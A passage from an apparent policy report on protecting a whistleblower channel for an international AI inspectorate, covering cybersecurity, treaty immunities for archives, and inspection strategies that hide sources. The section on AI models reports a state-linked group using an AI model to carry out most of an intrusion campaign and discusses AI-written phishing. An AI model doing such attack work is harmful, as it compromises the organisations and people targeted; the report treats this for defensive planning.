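A small system is easier to keep up to date. The Red Cross installs tens of thousands of software patches a year, and the hackers got in because it had not installed one in time. The channel would run only a few programs, so its operators could install an urgent patch within a day or take the server offline until they had. Moving to a large cloud platform would not remove the danger. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports sources' claims that hackers broke into the US Air Force's main cloud platform.

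Encryption did not protect the Red Cross's data, because the hackers posed as legitimate users and administrators. An intruder in the triage unit could likewise read whatever the officers can open without the custodians, which would be about 40 reports at any moment at the rate estimated earlier. Over 70 days, the intruder could read about 400 new reports as well, and perhaps 22 of the 440 would describe possible serious violations. The inspectorate can reduce these numbers by keeping little data where officers can open it and by detecting intruders before many new reports arrive.

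To detect intruders, the computers should immediately copy each log entry to a recorder that nobody can erase remotely. The recorder should keep only staff and administrator actions and software changes, not visitors' connection times.

The inspectorate's personnel and procurement files need protection too. In 2024, extortionists stole such files from the UN's development agency, which learned of the theft from an outside warning (UNDP 2024). A state could use similar files to identify the triage unit's staff and computer suppliers. The unit should keep its own copies offline and leave its members' roles out of the main personnel system.

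### Wireless devices, phones, visitors and deliveries

In The Hague, one officer carried a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a small device that can imitate a network a laptop has joined before. The laptop may connect automatically, and the attacker can then show its user a fake login page.

The triage unit should have no Wi-Fi. Its operators should remove the wireless parts from every computer and put the unit's rooms in the middle of the building, behind metal shielding that blocks signals from hidden transmitters. The inspectorate should also choose a site without a hotel next door, control the nearest parking spaces, and scan regularly for unfamiliar signals.

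Staff phones are dangerous even if nobody has hacked them. *Chinese APT uses SS7, Diameter attacks to spy on targets* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a group that breaks into Asian phone companies and exploits the protocols that networks use to exchange information about calls and subscribers. Such attacks can reveal a phone's location or intercept text messages. If a state saw both case officers travel to the office at midnight, it could guess that a source needed help.

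Everyone in the building should therefore leave their phones in lockers at the entrance, so that the triage unit doesn't stand out. Officers called in at night should leave theirs at home. Staff should log in with physical security keys, not codes sent by text message. A modern key checks the website's address, which protects the user from imitation sites like those the GRU set up. Staff should not discuss cases on messaging apps. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, hackers compromised Tchap, the French state's encrypted messaging service.

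Members of the unit should not open reports while travelling. For a conference, they should borrow a laptop that has never held a password for the channel, and the operators should wipe it afterwards.

Delegates, cleaners and repair engineers could all plant a device. The inspectorate should receive government delegations in another building, and the unit's staff could clean their own rooms. Two staff members should watch any outside technician throughout the visit.

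Deliveries are harder to control, because a state could intercept a parcel or order a supplier to alter its contents. Staff could instead buy computers and keyboards in person, from shops chosen at random in several countries. The state would then not know in advance which machines to alter, but this would not protect against a flaw built into every machine of that model.

### Warning people who may never log in again

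After its 2023 breach, the ICC promised to contact people directly if it found that hackers had compromised their data. The Red Cross made phone calls, wrote letters and sent teams to remote communities to notify people whose data was breached. An inspectorate could not do this for a source who had left no name. A warning in her mailbox might go unread, and logging in to read it could expose her if hackers still controlled the server.

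A warning of a breach has to reach a source through something she already reads or hears. The inspectorate could publish a short status notice every month in several newspapers and on international radio, and announce any breach in the same places. The submission page would tell each source where to look. Radio is useful in a censored country because neither the station nor the state can log who listens to an ordinary broadcast. If a notice does not appear, the source should assume that the channel is unsafe.

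The announcement should not require a source to call anyone or visit a website. After the Red Cross breach, Australian Red Cross's notice listed 15 languages besides English and gave a 24-hour hotline number. An inspectorate should also provide translations, but it should leave out the hotline.

A useful announcement would give the quarter in which the exposed reports arrived, but not the exact date, which could help other states narrow their search. It would also state whether the intruder could have read the reports, and tell sources to stop using their mailboxes, destroy any written codenames, and seek a lawyer abroad if they can do so safely. If staff can't tell what the intruder copied, they should assume, as the Red Cross did, that it was everything within reach.

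The inspectorate should also disclose any breach quickly. In September 2019 the UN told its staff only that it was doing maintenance work, and a leak revealed four months later that it had been hacked. The Red Cross notified its Australian society within two days of confirming its own breach. Two days would be a sensible limit for the inspectorate too, which could use that time to help sources whose names it knows before the announcement alerts their governments.

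A state might issue false warnings to frighten sources or lure them to a website that records their visits. After hackers breached the World Anti-Doping Agency, some users received emails falsely claiming that its president wanted to speak to them about the attack. The inspectorate should promise never to include a link in a warning or ask a source to make contact.

The inspectorate should also prepare for altered documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the GRU hackers changed some of the WADA records they published and contacted about 186 reporters to promote the leaks. If a state published an altered report, staff could prove the change using the commitments described earlier. But a public correction would confirm that the rest of the report was genuine, so staff should show the proof only to an arbitrator, in private.

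### What AI models change

AI models reduce the skilled labour needed for a break-in. In November 2025, the American developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. If so, the same people could attack five to ten times as many targets. The estimate is the company's own, however, and the model's reports sometimes listed stolen passwords that did not work.

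The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a month later that the models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Models have improved considerably since then. But test results do not show how well models would do against alert defenders, and the role of AI in real attacks is often uncertain. Canada confirmed a breach of its export permit system in December 2026, amid suspected AI-assisted attacks on federal networks, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026). It was still unclear whether the hackers had exposed any data.

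The most urgent change for an inspectorate may be that it has less time to install patches. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version, and an AI model can help them write an attack before slower organizations update. They could also use a model to write a different, convincing phishing email to each of the unit's 17 members, in that member's own language. Security keys would still protect the account of a member who was tricked into giving up a password.

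SecureDrop's code is public, so the inspectorate could also have several models search each new version for flaws before installing it. People would still have to check the findings and repair the flaws. Physical isolation should remain valuable, because an attacker's model cannot reach a disconnected computer over the internet. But the model could write a malicious file for someone to upload, so the inspectorate would still need its precautions for opening files.

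The laboratories under inspection may hold the strongest AI models. They can use a model internally before releasing it, without the restrictions they place on public users. A laboratory that wanted to identify an engineer who had used the channel, or a government that could order the laboratory to help, might therefore find a flaw in the channel's software before anyone outside could. If the inspectorate used that laboratory's commercial service to help defend the channel, the laboratory might also see which parts of the channel worried the inspectorate's staff.

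The inspectorate should use commercial models only for public code, and run models on its own machines for anything that describes its network. The agreement could also require developers to let the inspectorate's testers use their strongest models for defensive work before releasing them. A dishonest developer might supply a weaker version, so the inspectorate should still assume that some attackers have better tools than it does.

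### Tests before the channel opens

The Red Cross put its systems back online only after outside specialists had run penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. An inspectorate should arrange similar tests before it opens, when it has no real reports that a test could endanger. The testers should come from several countries and test the building and staff as well as the software.

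| What the reviewers do | Result that should delay opening |
|---|---|
| Attack from the office network with an administrator's password | They reach any computer used by the channel |
| Park outside for a week with an antenna | They detect a signal from the triage rooms or capture a working password |
| Send every member of staff tailored phishing emails | A stolen password lets them log in |
| Upload malicious files as a source | A file reaches another source's material or sends out a signal |
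| Plant a harmless intruder program | Staff do not find it within three days |
| Pose as a repair engineer, and swap a keyboard in a delivery | They enter the rooms alone, or staff connect the keyboard |
| Copy the server's disks and memory | They find network addresses, login times or messages that staff should have deleted |
| Search the software with the strongest models available | They find a serious flaw that nobody has repaired |
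| Announce an invented breach to 20 volunteers who never log in again | More than two have not heard the warning after a week |

An intruder found after three working days could have read about 64 reports (the 40 already there and 24 new ones), compared with 440 over 70 calendar days. An employee opening a phishing email should not by itself delay the launch. Someone eventually will open one, and the security keys should prevent the attacker from logging in.

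Passing a security test shows only that the reviewers could not break in, and they probably had less time and money than an intelligence service would have. If the channel fails, the inspectorate should fix the fault and have different reviewers repeat the test. No government should be able to waive a failed test to meet a launch date, since that government might be planning to read the reports.

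## Securing legal protection for archives and data

A government that failed to hack the inspectorate's computers could send the police to seize them, or order a custodian to hand over its share of a key. The premises and archives of international organizations are legally inviolable, which means that authorities may not search, seize or interfere with them. These organizations usually also have immunity from legal process, so a court cannot order them to produce a file. Both rules bind only the states that have accepted them, and neither would cover a new inspectorate until states agreed to extend it.

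### What the existing agreements protect

Most later agreements follow the convention that the United Nations (1946) adopted for itself. It makes UN archives inviolable "wherever located", along with all documents that the UN owns or holds. Protection for documents held would matter for a reporting channel, because the police could not seize a laboratory document that an engineer had sent to the inspectorate, even if the laboratory argued that it still owned the document.

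The United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947) covers bodies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization. Its archive clause, in the text registered by the United Nations (1949), is almost identical. But according to a copy of the United Nations treaty register, a state that joins has duties only towards the agencies it names. The United States has never joined.

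The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have their own agreements. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) repeats the archive clause. The more modern headquarters agreement between the Netherlands and the OPCW (1997) counts computer data as part of the archives, which it protects "by whomsoever held".

| Agreement | Whom it binds | Who can waive immunity |
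|---|---|---|
| UN, 1946 | UN members that have joined it | The UN for itself, the Secretary-General for staff and experts, and the Security Council for the Secretary-General |
| Specialized agencies, 1947 | States that have joined it, for each agency they name | The agency |
| IAEA, 1959 | IAEA members that have accepted it, apart from any clauses they reserved | The IAEA |
| OPCW headquarters, 1997 | The OPCW and the Netherlands | The OPCW |

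The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW the privileges it needs in every member state, but the OPCW also needs bilateral agreements with individual countries to fill in the details. One such agreement, published in the Hungarian legal database njt.hu, also makes the OPCW's archives inviolable wherever they are. A new body can also use existing rules. When the Netherlands hosted an office of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated chemical attacks in Syria, the host agreement applied the 1946 convention to the mechanism's archives (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2016).

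An AI inspectorate should put its main protections in the founding treaty, so that every party accepts them on joining. The IAEA's members can stay out of its separate agreement on legal protections, attach reservations to it, or leave it on a year's notice. A state that left could seize any files still on its territory once the year was over.

These rules seem to work well in ordinary disputes. According to *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015), the OPCW had protected its privileges with almost no legal conflicts. But the rules did not deter the Russian team that targeted the OPCW's Wi-Fi in 2018.

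### Where staff and sources are still exposed

Under the IAEA agreement, ordinary officials have immunity for what they say, write and do in their jobs, but not general immunity from arrest. Inspectors and outside experts have that immunity while on a mission, to the extent their work requires it, and their papers are inviolable. Under the same rules, a case officer on a private trip would have less protection than an inspector on a mission.

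The UN and the IAEA must also send governments the names of the officials who have immunity. An AI inspectorate should list its staff alphabetically under a few general titles so that the list does not show who works in the triage unit.

A government prosecuting the engineer might want her case officer to testify. The IAEA must waive an official's immunity if it believes that the immunity would obstruct justice and that a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. An AI inspectorate with the same rule could refuse to waive the case officer's immunity, but a director-general under pressure from that government might agree to do so. The treaty should forbid any waiver that could reveal a source unless the source and the outside panel both consent.

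In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declined to hear a former Red Cross interpreter who was willing to testify, because the Red Cross had a right to keep its work confidential. An inspectorate needs the same right, with an exception for prosecuting its own staff. Otherwise an officer who sold a source's name could use it to avoid prosecution. A court could hear such a case in private and refer to the source by number.

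States could also argue that the inspectorate abuses its privileges by using the channel to collect classified information from their citizens. The IAEA agreement lets a state withhold a privilege if the parties or the International Court of Justice find that the agency has abused it, provided this does not stop the agency from doing its main work. The treaty should therefore list receiving such information among the inspectorate's main functions.

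A source also could not count on staying in the inspectorate's building. The OPCW, for example, must prevent people from using its headquarters to avoid arrest under Dutch law or extradition to another country. An inspectorate's host agreement should exempt sources from any such rule and bar the host from extraditing them for making a report.

### A leaked cable in a British court

Inviolability might also stop a government from using a stolen report in court. The fullest recent discussion of this question is the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973. In 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands and banned commercial fishing there. Bancoult, who chaired a group representing the islanders, argued that the reserve's real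 purpose was to stop them from returning.

His main evidence was a cable from the US embassy in London, which newspapers had obtained through WikiLeaks. According to the cable, a British official had told American diplomats that a marine park would "put paid to resettlement claims". The British government objected that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable. The first court excluded the cable, but the Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake.

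The Supreme Court also held that the first court should have admitted the cable, for two reasons. First, the embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy's own archive. Second, the cable was no longer confidential, because it had been published in a newspaper. Bancoult still lost, because most of the judges thought the cable could not have changed the outcome.

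The judges nevertheless held that inviolability does more than stop officials from seizing papers. A court normally also violates an embassy's archive if it accepts a stolen, unpublished embassy document as evidence. The judges drew on a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, whose archives had the same protection as an embassy's. The House of Lords ruled in that case that a party could not use a council document if he knew that a member of staff had passed it on without permission. The Tin Council case is the closest British precedent for an inspectorate's files.

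### What the ruling means for stolen reports

If the same rules protected the inspectorate, a British prosecutor could not normally use a report that hackers had stolen and kept secret. But a hostile state could have the hackers publish the report first, as the GRU did with athletes' medical records. Bancoult had no part in the leak, and Lord Sumption, one of the judges, left open whether someone who had stolen and published a document could then rely on it. The treaty should ban the use of leaked files against a source, however many people have read them.

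Copies that the inspectorate gives to governments are another weak point. Under Lord Sumption's test, an electronic file belongs to an embassy's archive if embassy staff control access to it, either directly or through the terms on which they shared it. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale added that a confidentiality marking can be a form of control. If the inspectorate gave a case summary to the Executive Council without conditions, each member government's copy could lose its protection. Officials should read summaries in the inspectorate's building, or borrow numbered copies that the treaty defines as the inspectorate's property.

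The control test could also cause trouble for custodians. The inspectorate wants them to be independent enough to refuse a request, but a court might conclude that a university that can refuse has control of its own key share, and that the share is therefore not part of the inspectorate's archives. The treaty should declare every share part of those archives, regardless of who controls it.

A government might also claim an exception to this protection for national security. In the 1940s, a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy, based partly on papers that a defector had taken from the embassy. The UK Supreme Court noted that the decision was controversial but did not need to decide whether it was right. A government prosecuting an engineer for revealing a classified training run would probably cite the Canadian decision, so the treaty should expressly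 rule out the exception.

The British ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. It also concerns evidence, and a security service that steals a report can act on it without going to court. The service could follow the engineer until she made a mistake, or dismiss her for another reason. It could also later tell a court that it had found her through the laboratory's access logs rather than the report.

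### Files on a commercial cloud

The OPCW's phrase "by whomsoever held" should cover a file on a supplier's server, at least in the Netherlands. But the supplier's own government may order it to hand over the file and forbid it to tell the inspectorate, which then cannot claim immunity because it does not know about the order.

Keeping the reporting server in a neutral country may not protect its data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Neither law expressly removes an international organization's immunity, but a supplier may have little reason to challenge its own government to defend that immunity.

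The contract should require the supplier to direct every government request to the inspectorate and to challenge any order that forbids this. End-to-end encryption would provide better protection, but an order could still force the supplier to hand over whatever metadata it keeps. A source's mailbox should therefore never be on a cloud service that logs visits.

### Losing a service without losing a file

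A state can disrupt an organization without opening any of its files. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. The order bars Americans and American companies from providing services to the people sanctioned. The first person sanctioned was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan.

That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The accounts agree that Khan was disconnected, but who made the decision remains disputed.

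In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Changing software makes it harder for one foreign supplier to interrupt the court's work, but it does not restore a sanctioned official's bank account or credit card.

The 1946 convention lets the UN hold and move money free of financial controls, and the OPCW has a similar right in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities must also use their powers to keep the OPCW supplied with electricity and communications, and give it the same priority as essential government agencies if these services are interrupted. However, no host country can make an American company keep serving a customer that the United States has sanctioned. A clause in the court's treaty would not have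 bound the United States either, because it is not a party to that treaty.

An AI agreement that included the United States and China could ban both from sanctioning the inspectorate, its staff or its suppliers. The inspectorate should still prepare for a party to break this promise. For example, sanctions might prevent SecureDrop's American developers from helping the inspectorate, so it would need its own developers who could repair the software. It would also need a tested plan for running the channel if every American or every Chinese supplier withdrew on the same day.

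### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia stores legally protected copies of important databases in a data centre owned by the government of Luxembourg, so that it could keep working if an attack or invasion disabled its systems at home. People call the site a data embassy, but the Vienna Convention was written for diplomatic missions, so the two countries signed a separate agreement in 2017 under which Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable.

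An inspectorate could use Estonia's arrangement for its second reporting system, in a country other than its main host. The inspectorate should own the machines and keep the encryption keys elsewhere, because the second host would still control the electricity and the roads to the site. The agreement would not bind a third country that wanted to hack the site. Estonia's arrangement also has not faced a demand for access from a powerful ally of the host, which is the test that matters most to an inspectorate.

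### The Red Cross and a digital emblem

The Red Cross has a similar need to keep governments from using its data for their own purposes. In 2019, states and Red Cross societies adopted a resolution urging that nobody request or use the personal data of separated families for purposes incompatible with humanitarian work. The resolution is not a treaty, but its principle would suit the inspectorate. Governments that saw the inspectorate's information should be allowed to use it only to check compliance with the agreement, never to look for the person who supplied it.

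In 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a digital emblem, a mark that software could recognize on the computers of hospitals and humanitarian organizations. Like a red cross painted on a hospital roof, it would signal to attackers in a war that the law protects the target. The committee acknowledged that the mark could also help malicious hackers find these computers.

The inspectorate would have no right to use the Red Cross's emblem, and an emblem of its own would offer little protection. It might prevent accidental damage and make it harder for a state to claim that it did not know whose server it had attacked. But it would also help a spy find the engineer's report. The inspectorate should mark its public website, if anything, and leave the triage unit's machines unmarked.

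### Clauses to negotiate

This law does not prevent covert theft. A state that secretly copies a file can deny having it, and the inspectorate may not be able to prove otherwise. The law also does not by itself protect a source in her own country, because her flat, laptop and phone are not part of an international archive. Her government can question her even if it cannot question the inspectorate.

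Legal protection is worth having because it gives honest governments, courts and suppliers a reason to refuse an order, and gives a state more to lose from an open seizure. The table lists what the inspectorate should ask for. The host agreement should repeat the treaty's protections in terms that local police and courts can apply.

| Clause | Where it belongs | Why the older texts are not enough |
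|---|---|---|
| Archives include all data, backups, logs and keys, encrypted or not, whoever holds them | Both | The UN and IAEA texts do not mention electronic data |
| Every key share is part of the archives, and custodians' staff have the immunity of experts on a mission, even against their own state | Treaty, and an agreement with each custodian's country | A court might decide that a custodian controls its own share |
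| Nobody may open, scan or detain a courier's sealed bag or the devices in it | Both | The IAEA text allows states to negotiate security precautions |
| All communications between the inspectorate and any source are inviolable, and contacting it is not a crime | Both | The OPCW text protects "official communications", which might not include a private person's report |
| No staff member, custodian or supplier may be made to testify about a source | Both | The head of an organization can usually waive immunity |
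| No authority may use a stolen or leaked file against a source, even after publication or on security grounds | Treaty | The Bancoult ruling allows the use of some published documents |
| Copies lent to governments remain the inspectorate's property, and governments may use them only to check compliance | Treaty | A shared copy may become part of the recipient's archive |
| No party may sanction the inspectorate, its staff or its suppliers | Treaty | A host's promise to maintain services does not bind other states |
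| The host will act against electronic surveillance from nearby buildings and vehicles | Host agreement | The OPCW text mentions intruders and disturbances |
| Files stay closed during any dispute, and remain protected after a state leaves | Both | The IAEA agreement ends for a state one year after it gives notice |

States may resist the clause that makes contact with the inspectorate lawful, because it would limit their secrecy laws. The inspectorate should not trade this clause for stronger protection of its own building, because without it a government could still imprison an engineer for writing to the inspectorate, even if it left the archive untouched.

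## Acting on a report without exposing the source

Even if nobody outside the triage unit reads the engineer's report, inspectors can expose her by going straight to the machines and logs she described. If they don't inspect them, she has taken a risk for nothing and the training job continues.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a paper in economic theory, models this problem as a game between an authority, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. When the authority intervenes mainly after reports, the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention that someone has talked, which makes the threats more effective. If the authority responds too readily to reports, it stops receiving them.

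### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors may visit a suspected site only when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, so every such visit reveals that the inspectorate has such information. The inspected state may still wonder whether it came from an employee, a satellite or a foreign intelligence service.

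Any party can request an inspection, and the Executive Council can also propose one. The current draft requires the council's consensus, while the version from If Anyone Builds It requires a majority. Until other states joined the United States and China on the council, a majority would still require both of them. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

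The host country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. Until then, others may watch the site, and officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles that leave. This makes it harder to remove chips, but staff inside can still delete logs. The wording also does not exclude officials of the accused state, who could use the searches to look for notes in an engineer's bag.

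The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, or about one every 18 days. This limit protects laboratories from harassment, but it also makes each visit more likely to expose a source. A state could also use up the quota for its own territory by sending false reports about harmless sites there.

Both the inspected state and the party that requested the visit must approve the inspectors. The inspected state could therefore favour inspectors it expects to disclose what they know. The inspectorate should give the team a list of rooms and records to check without saying whether a report prompted the visit.

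### How much a visit reveals

Bayes' rule shows how much a visit should raise the state's suspicion that someone has reported. Let *r* be the probability the state gave to a report before the visit, *a* the chance of a visit if there was a report, and *b* the chance of a visit if there was none. After a visit, the probability of a report is

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has reported a given site. Among 10,000 similar sites, 100 would have been reported and 9,900 would not. If the inspectorate visits 80% of the reported sites and 2% of the others within a year, it makes 80 visits because of reports and 198 for other reasons. The chance that a report prompted any one visit is 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

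If the rates are 40% and 20%, the figures are 40 and 1,980, and the chance falls to about 2%, but 60 of the 100 reports go unanswered that year.

| Chance of a visit after a report | Chance of a visit otherwise | Suspicion after a visit | Visits a year to 100 sites without reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 29% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 20 |
| 40% | 20% | 2% | 20 |
| 80% | 40% | 2% | 40 |

Most of the protection comes from visiting more sites that no one has reported. Raising the share of these sites visited from 2% to 20% reduces suspicion from 29% to 4%, while inspectors still follow up 80% of reports. Halving the follow-up rate then reduces suspicion by only two more percentage points. The inspectorate should therefore pay for more random visits before it starts ignoring credible reports.

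These figures measure suspicion that someone reported. To estimate the danger to one person, the inspectorate can multiply them by her share of suspicion within the team. The engineer's share was 60%, so after a visit, suspicion that she reported would be about 17% under the first policy and about 2% under the second.

The state may have other reasons to suspect a leak. If it already thought a report was 20% likely, a visit under the second policy would raise that to 50%. The calculation also assumes that the state knows the inspection rates and reasons carefully. A security service might instead question the whole team after every visit.

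### Random visits as cover

Random visits let inspectors go to a site without suggesting that someone reported it. The MIRI draft rules out random challenge inspections by requiring credible information for each one. But Article VII provides for continuous verification at declared data centres, which may include resident inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared jobs. The engineer works at a declared site, so inspectors could look into her report during their ordinary work there, without asking the council for a challenge inspection.

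A secret data centre gets no routine inspections. Suppose the agreement also allowed random visits to large industrial buildings, and inspectors visited 20 out of 10,000 each year, plus 80% of the buildings named in reports. If the secret site's operators had put the chance of a report at 1%, a visit would raise it to 80%. An electrician who reported the site might still be fairly safe if he were one of 2,000 builders, guards, suppliers and other workers who knew about it, because suspicion spread equally among them would leave a 0.04% chance that he was the source. Random visits therefore protect sources best at declared sites, while people at a secret site may have to rely on the number of others who know about it.

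States will want proof that the inspectorate chooses sites fairly. The outside panel that hears complaints about the triage unit could check the selections in private and confirm only that inspectors made the promised number of random visits. A public lottery would let everyone see which visits did not come from the lottery.

An experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer suggests that people report more when a recorded complaint does not prove that they made one. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by telephone and automatically recorded a random subset of responses as complaints. Compared with direct questions, this increased reports of physical harassment by 290%, from a rate of 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9%. An engineer who fears prison may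 need much stronger protection than these workers did.

### Wider searches and standard questions

*Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, adopted in 1947 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), requires labour inspectors to keep the source of a complaint "absolutely confidential" and to give the employer no hint that a complaint prompted their visit. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) extend the duty of confidentiality to all the inspectorate's staff. They also recommend a standard procedure for visits and list visits made as part of wider campaigns among the points to consider.

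An AI inspectorate could similarly announce a campaign on a topic such as job scheduling and visit many data centres with the same list of requests. Inspectors should ask each site for three months of logs rather than just one night's. The standard questions already suggested for staff interviews should include a few that would reveal an undeclared training run.

The order in which inspectors search matters too. Suppose building 4 has 50 rows of machines and one ran the undeclared job. With visit rates of 80% and 20%, the visit alone raises suspicion to 4%. If inspectors go straight to the right row, which would happen by chance once in 50 visits, suspicion rises to 67%. If they check that row along with nine others chosen at random, it rises to 17%. If they check every row, it stays at 4%.

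Finding the violation also suggests that a report prompted the visit. If visits prompted by reports found it 70% of the time and random visits only 10%, a successful visit would raise the probability that there was a report to 22%. Inspectors should therefore copy the same records from every row and analyse them in their own building, so that the laboratory cannot see which entry interested them. They could also delay announcing the result if the violation has stopped.

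Wide searches give inspectors far more data to sort through, and laboratories can reasonably object that the requests expose unrelated trade secrets. Staff can rehearse answers to standard questions, but an unusual follow-up question can reveal what the inspectors know, so inspectors should save follow-up questions for a later round and put them to everyone.

Labour inspectors can also enter workplaces without notice at any hour, which the MIRI draft does not allow at suspected sites. But a 1995 labour protocol lets states require appointments and security clearances for inspections of the armed forces and some other public services. Governments would probably demand similar exceptions for military AI projects, where staff could erase the evidence with a day's warning.

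### Waiting before a visit

Delaying the visit helps protect the source if the state knows when the secret spread. Suppose eight people learned of the training job at a meeting, and the state thinks there is a 1% chance that one of them reported it. Inspectors make 20 random visits a year across 100 sites, so this site has about a 1% chance of a random visit in any 18-day period. If a report always led to a visit within 18 days, a visit in the 18 days after the meeting would raise the state's estimate that one of the eight reported the job to about 50%.

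If the inspectorate instead picked a random day in the following three months, suspicion would be about 17%, and the average wait would be about six weeks. Spreading visits over a year would lower suspicion to 5%, but the average wait would be six months, and the training run might be over by then.

The inspectorate can avoid an extra visit by replacing one already planned in the same country. It should choose visit dates at random in advance and keep them secret, then change only the destination when a report arrives. This method fails if several urgent reports arrive together, because the inspectorate must then either delay acting on some of them or visibly increase the number of visits.

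### Finding the evidence elsewhere

Inspectors with independent evidence can justify a visit without mentioning the report. The MIRI draft would require tracking new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared data centre, so a missing shipment could justify questions about a secret data centre. At a declared site, inspectors could compare chip use with the laboratory's declared jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on groups of servers could measure chip-hours (the number of chips in use multiplied by the hours they run).

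Suppose building 4 has 10,000 chips that all run for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 6 million, inspectors have a good reason to ask about the rest. But with a measurement error of 2%, or 144,000 chip-hours, a secret job that used 200 chips for all 30 days could go unnoticed.

Satellites can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not which job the chips are running. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement to the main verification methods. Asking a government for images of one building would reveal where the inspectorate was looking, so the inspectorate should buy commercial images of a whole region.

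Corroborating evidence does not hide the source if the state knows that the evidence inspectors cite could not have led them to the site. For example, the state may know that clouds covered the building on the day a satellite photograph was supposedly taken. The inspectorate should never invent a reason for an inspection, because one exposed lie would discredit its other findings. It should regularly compare meter readings at every declared site, so that it would have found a discrepancy in building 4 without the engineer's report.

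For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. As an emergency measure, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI data centres. Under the MIRI draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to explain. A laboratory could use those days to remove evidence. The inspectorate should ask for clarification only if a meter reading or public record could have prompted the question, and only after securing copies of the relevant data.

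### Iran and the documents it could not copy

The IAEA's experience shows that an inspectorate can use secret information from states, but that the resulting dispute can last a long time. Scher and colleagues note that the agency has used satellite images and documents from governments, including in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment.

The best-known dispute concerned documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear weapons. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine them properly. The agency showed Iranian officials some of the material, but reported in 2008 that it had received much of it only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. It asked the governments that had supplied the material to let it share more.

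The agency also gathered its own evidence through interviews and purchase records, and compared information from more than ten states. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of relevant work until the end of 2003, which Iran continued to deny.

This case supports using secret reports to decide what to investigate, since the agency could compare the documents with other evidence. It also shows the drawback of accepting information under conditions the supplier controls. An AI inspectorate should agree in advance with each government that supplies information on what it may show the accused state, because a ten-year dispute would end too late to stop a training run that lasts a few months.

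### The Lubanga case

A court cannot always rely on confidentiality in the same way. In June 2008, the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting child soldiers. His trial, the court's first, was due to begin ten days later.

Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court had failed to give the defence more than 200 documents that might help prove the innocence of Lubanga, a Congolese rebel militia chief, according to Scoop's *International Criminal Court suspends case against Congolese rebel militia chief* (2008). They had obtained material from the United Nations and others by promising to keep it confidential. The court's statute allows such promises when the prosecutor wants information solely to find new evidence. The judges thought the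 prosecutors had used this power far too broadly. UN News' *International Criminal Court suspends case against Congolese rebel militia chief* reports their finding that withholding the documents had prevented Lubanga from preparing his defence properly.

According to Opinio Juris' *The ICC Stays Lubanga's Prosecution* (2008), the prosecutor could disclose the evidence or face a real possibility that Lubanga would go free. The judges were willing to reconsider the stay if they and the appeal judges could see every document unredacted, according to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga Case*. They could then decide what the defence needed and how to provide it. The suppliers of the evidence eventually agreed to enough access for the judges to lift the stay in November 2008. The trial began in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

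The case stopped again in 2010, when the prosecutor refused to tell the defence the name of an intermediary who had helped to find witnesses. The prosecutor said the man needed protection first. The appeal judges overturned this second stay, ruling that the trial judges should first have tried penalties against the prosecution. An inspectorate that used a source's statement as evidence could face a similar demand to name the source.

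### Letting the accused state answer

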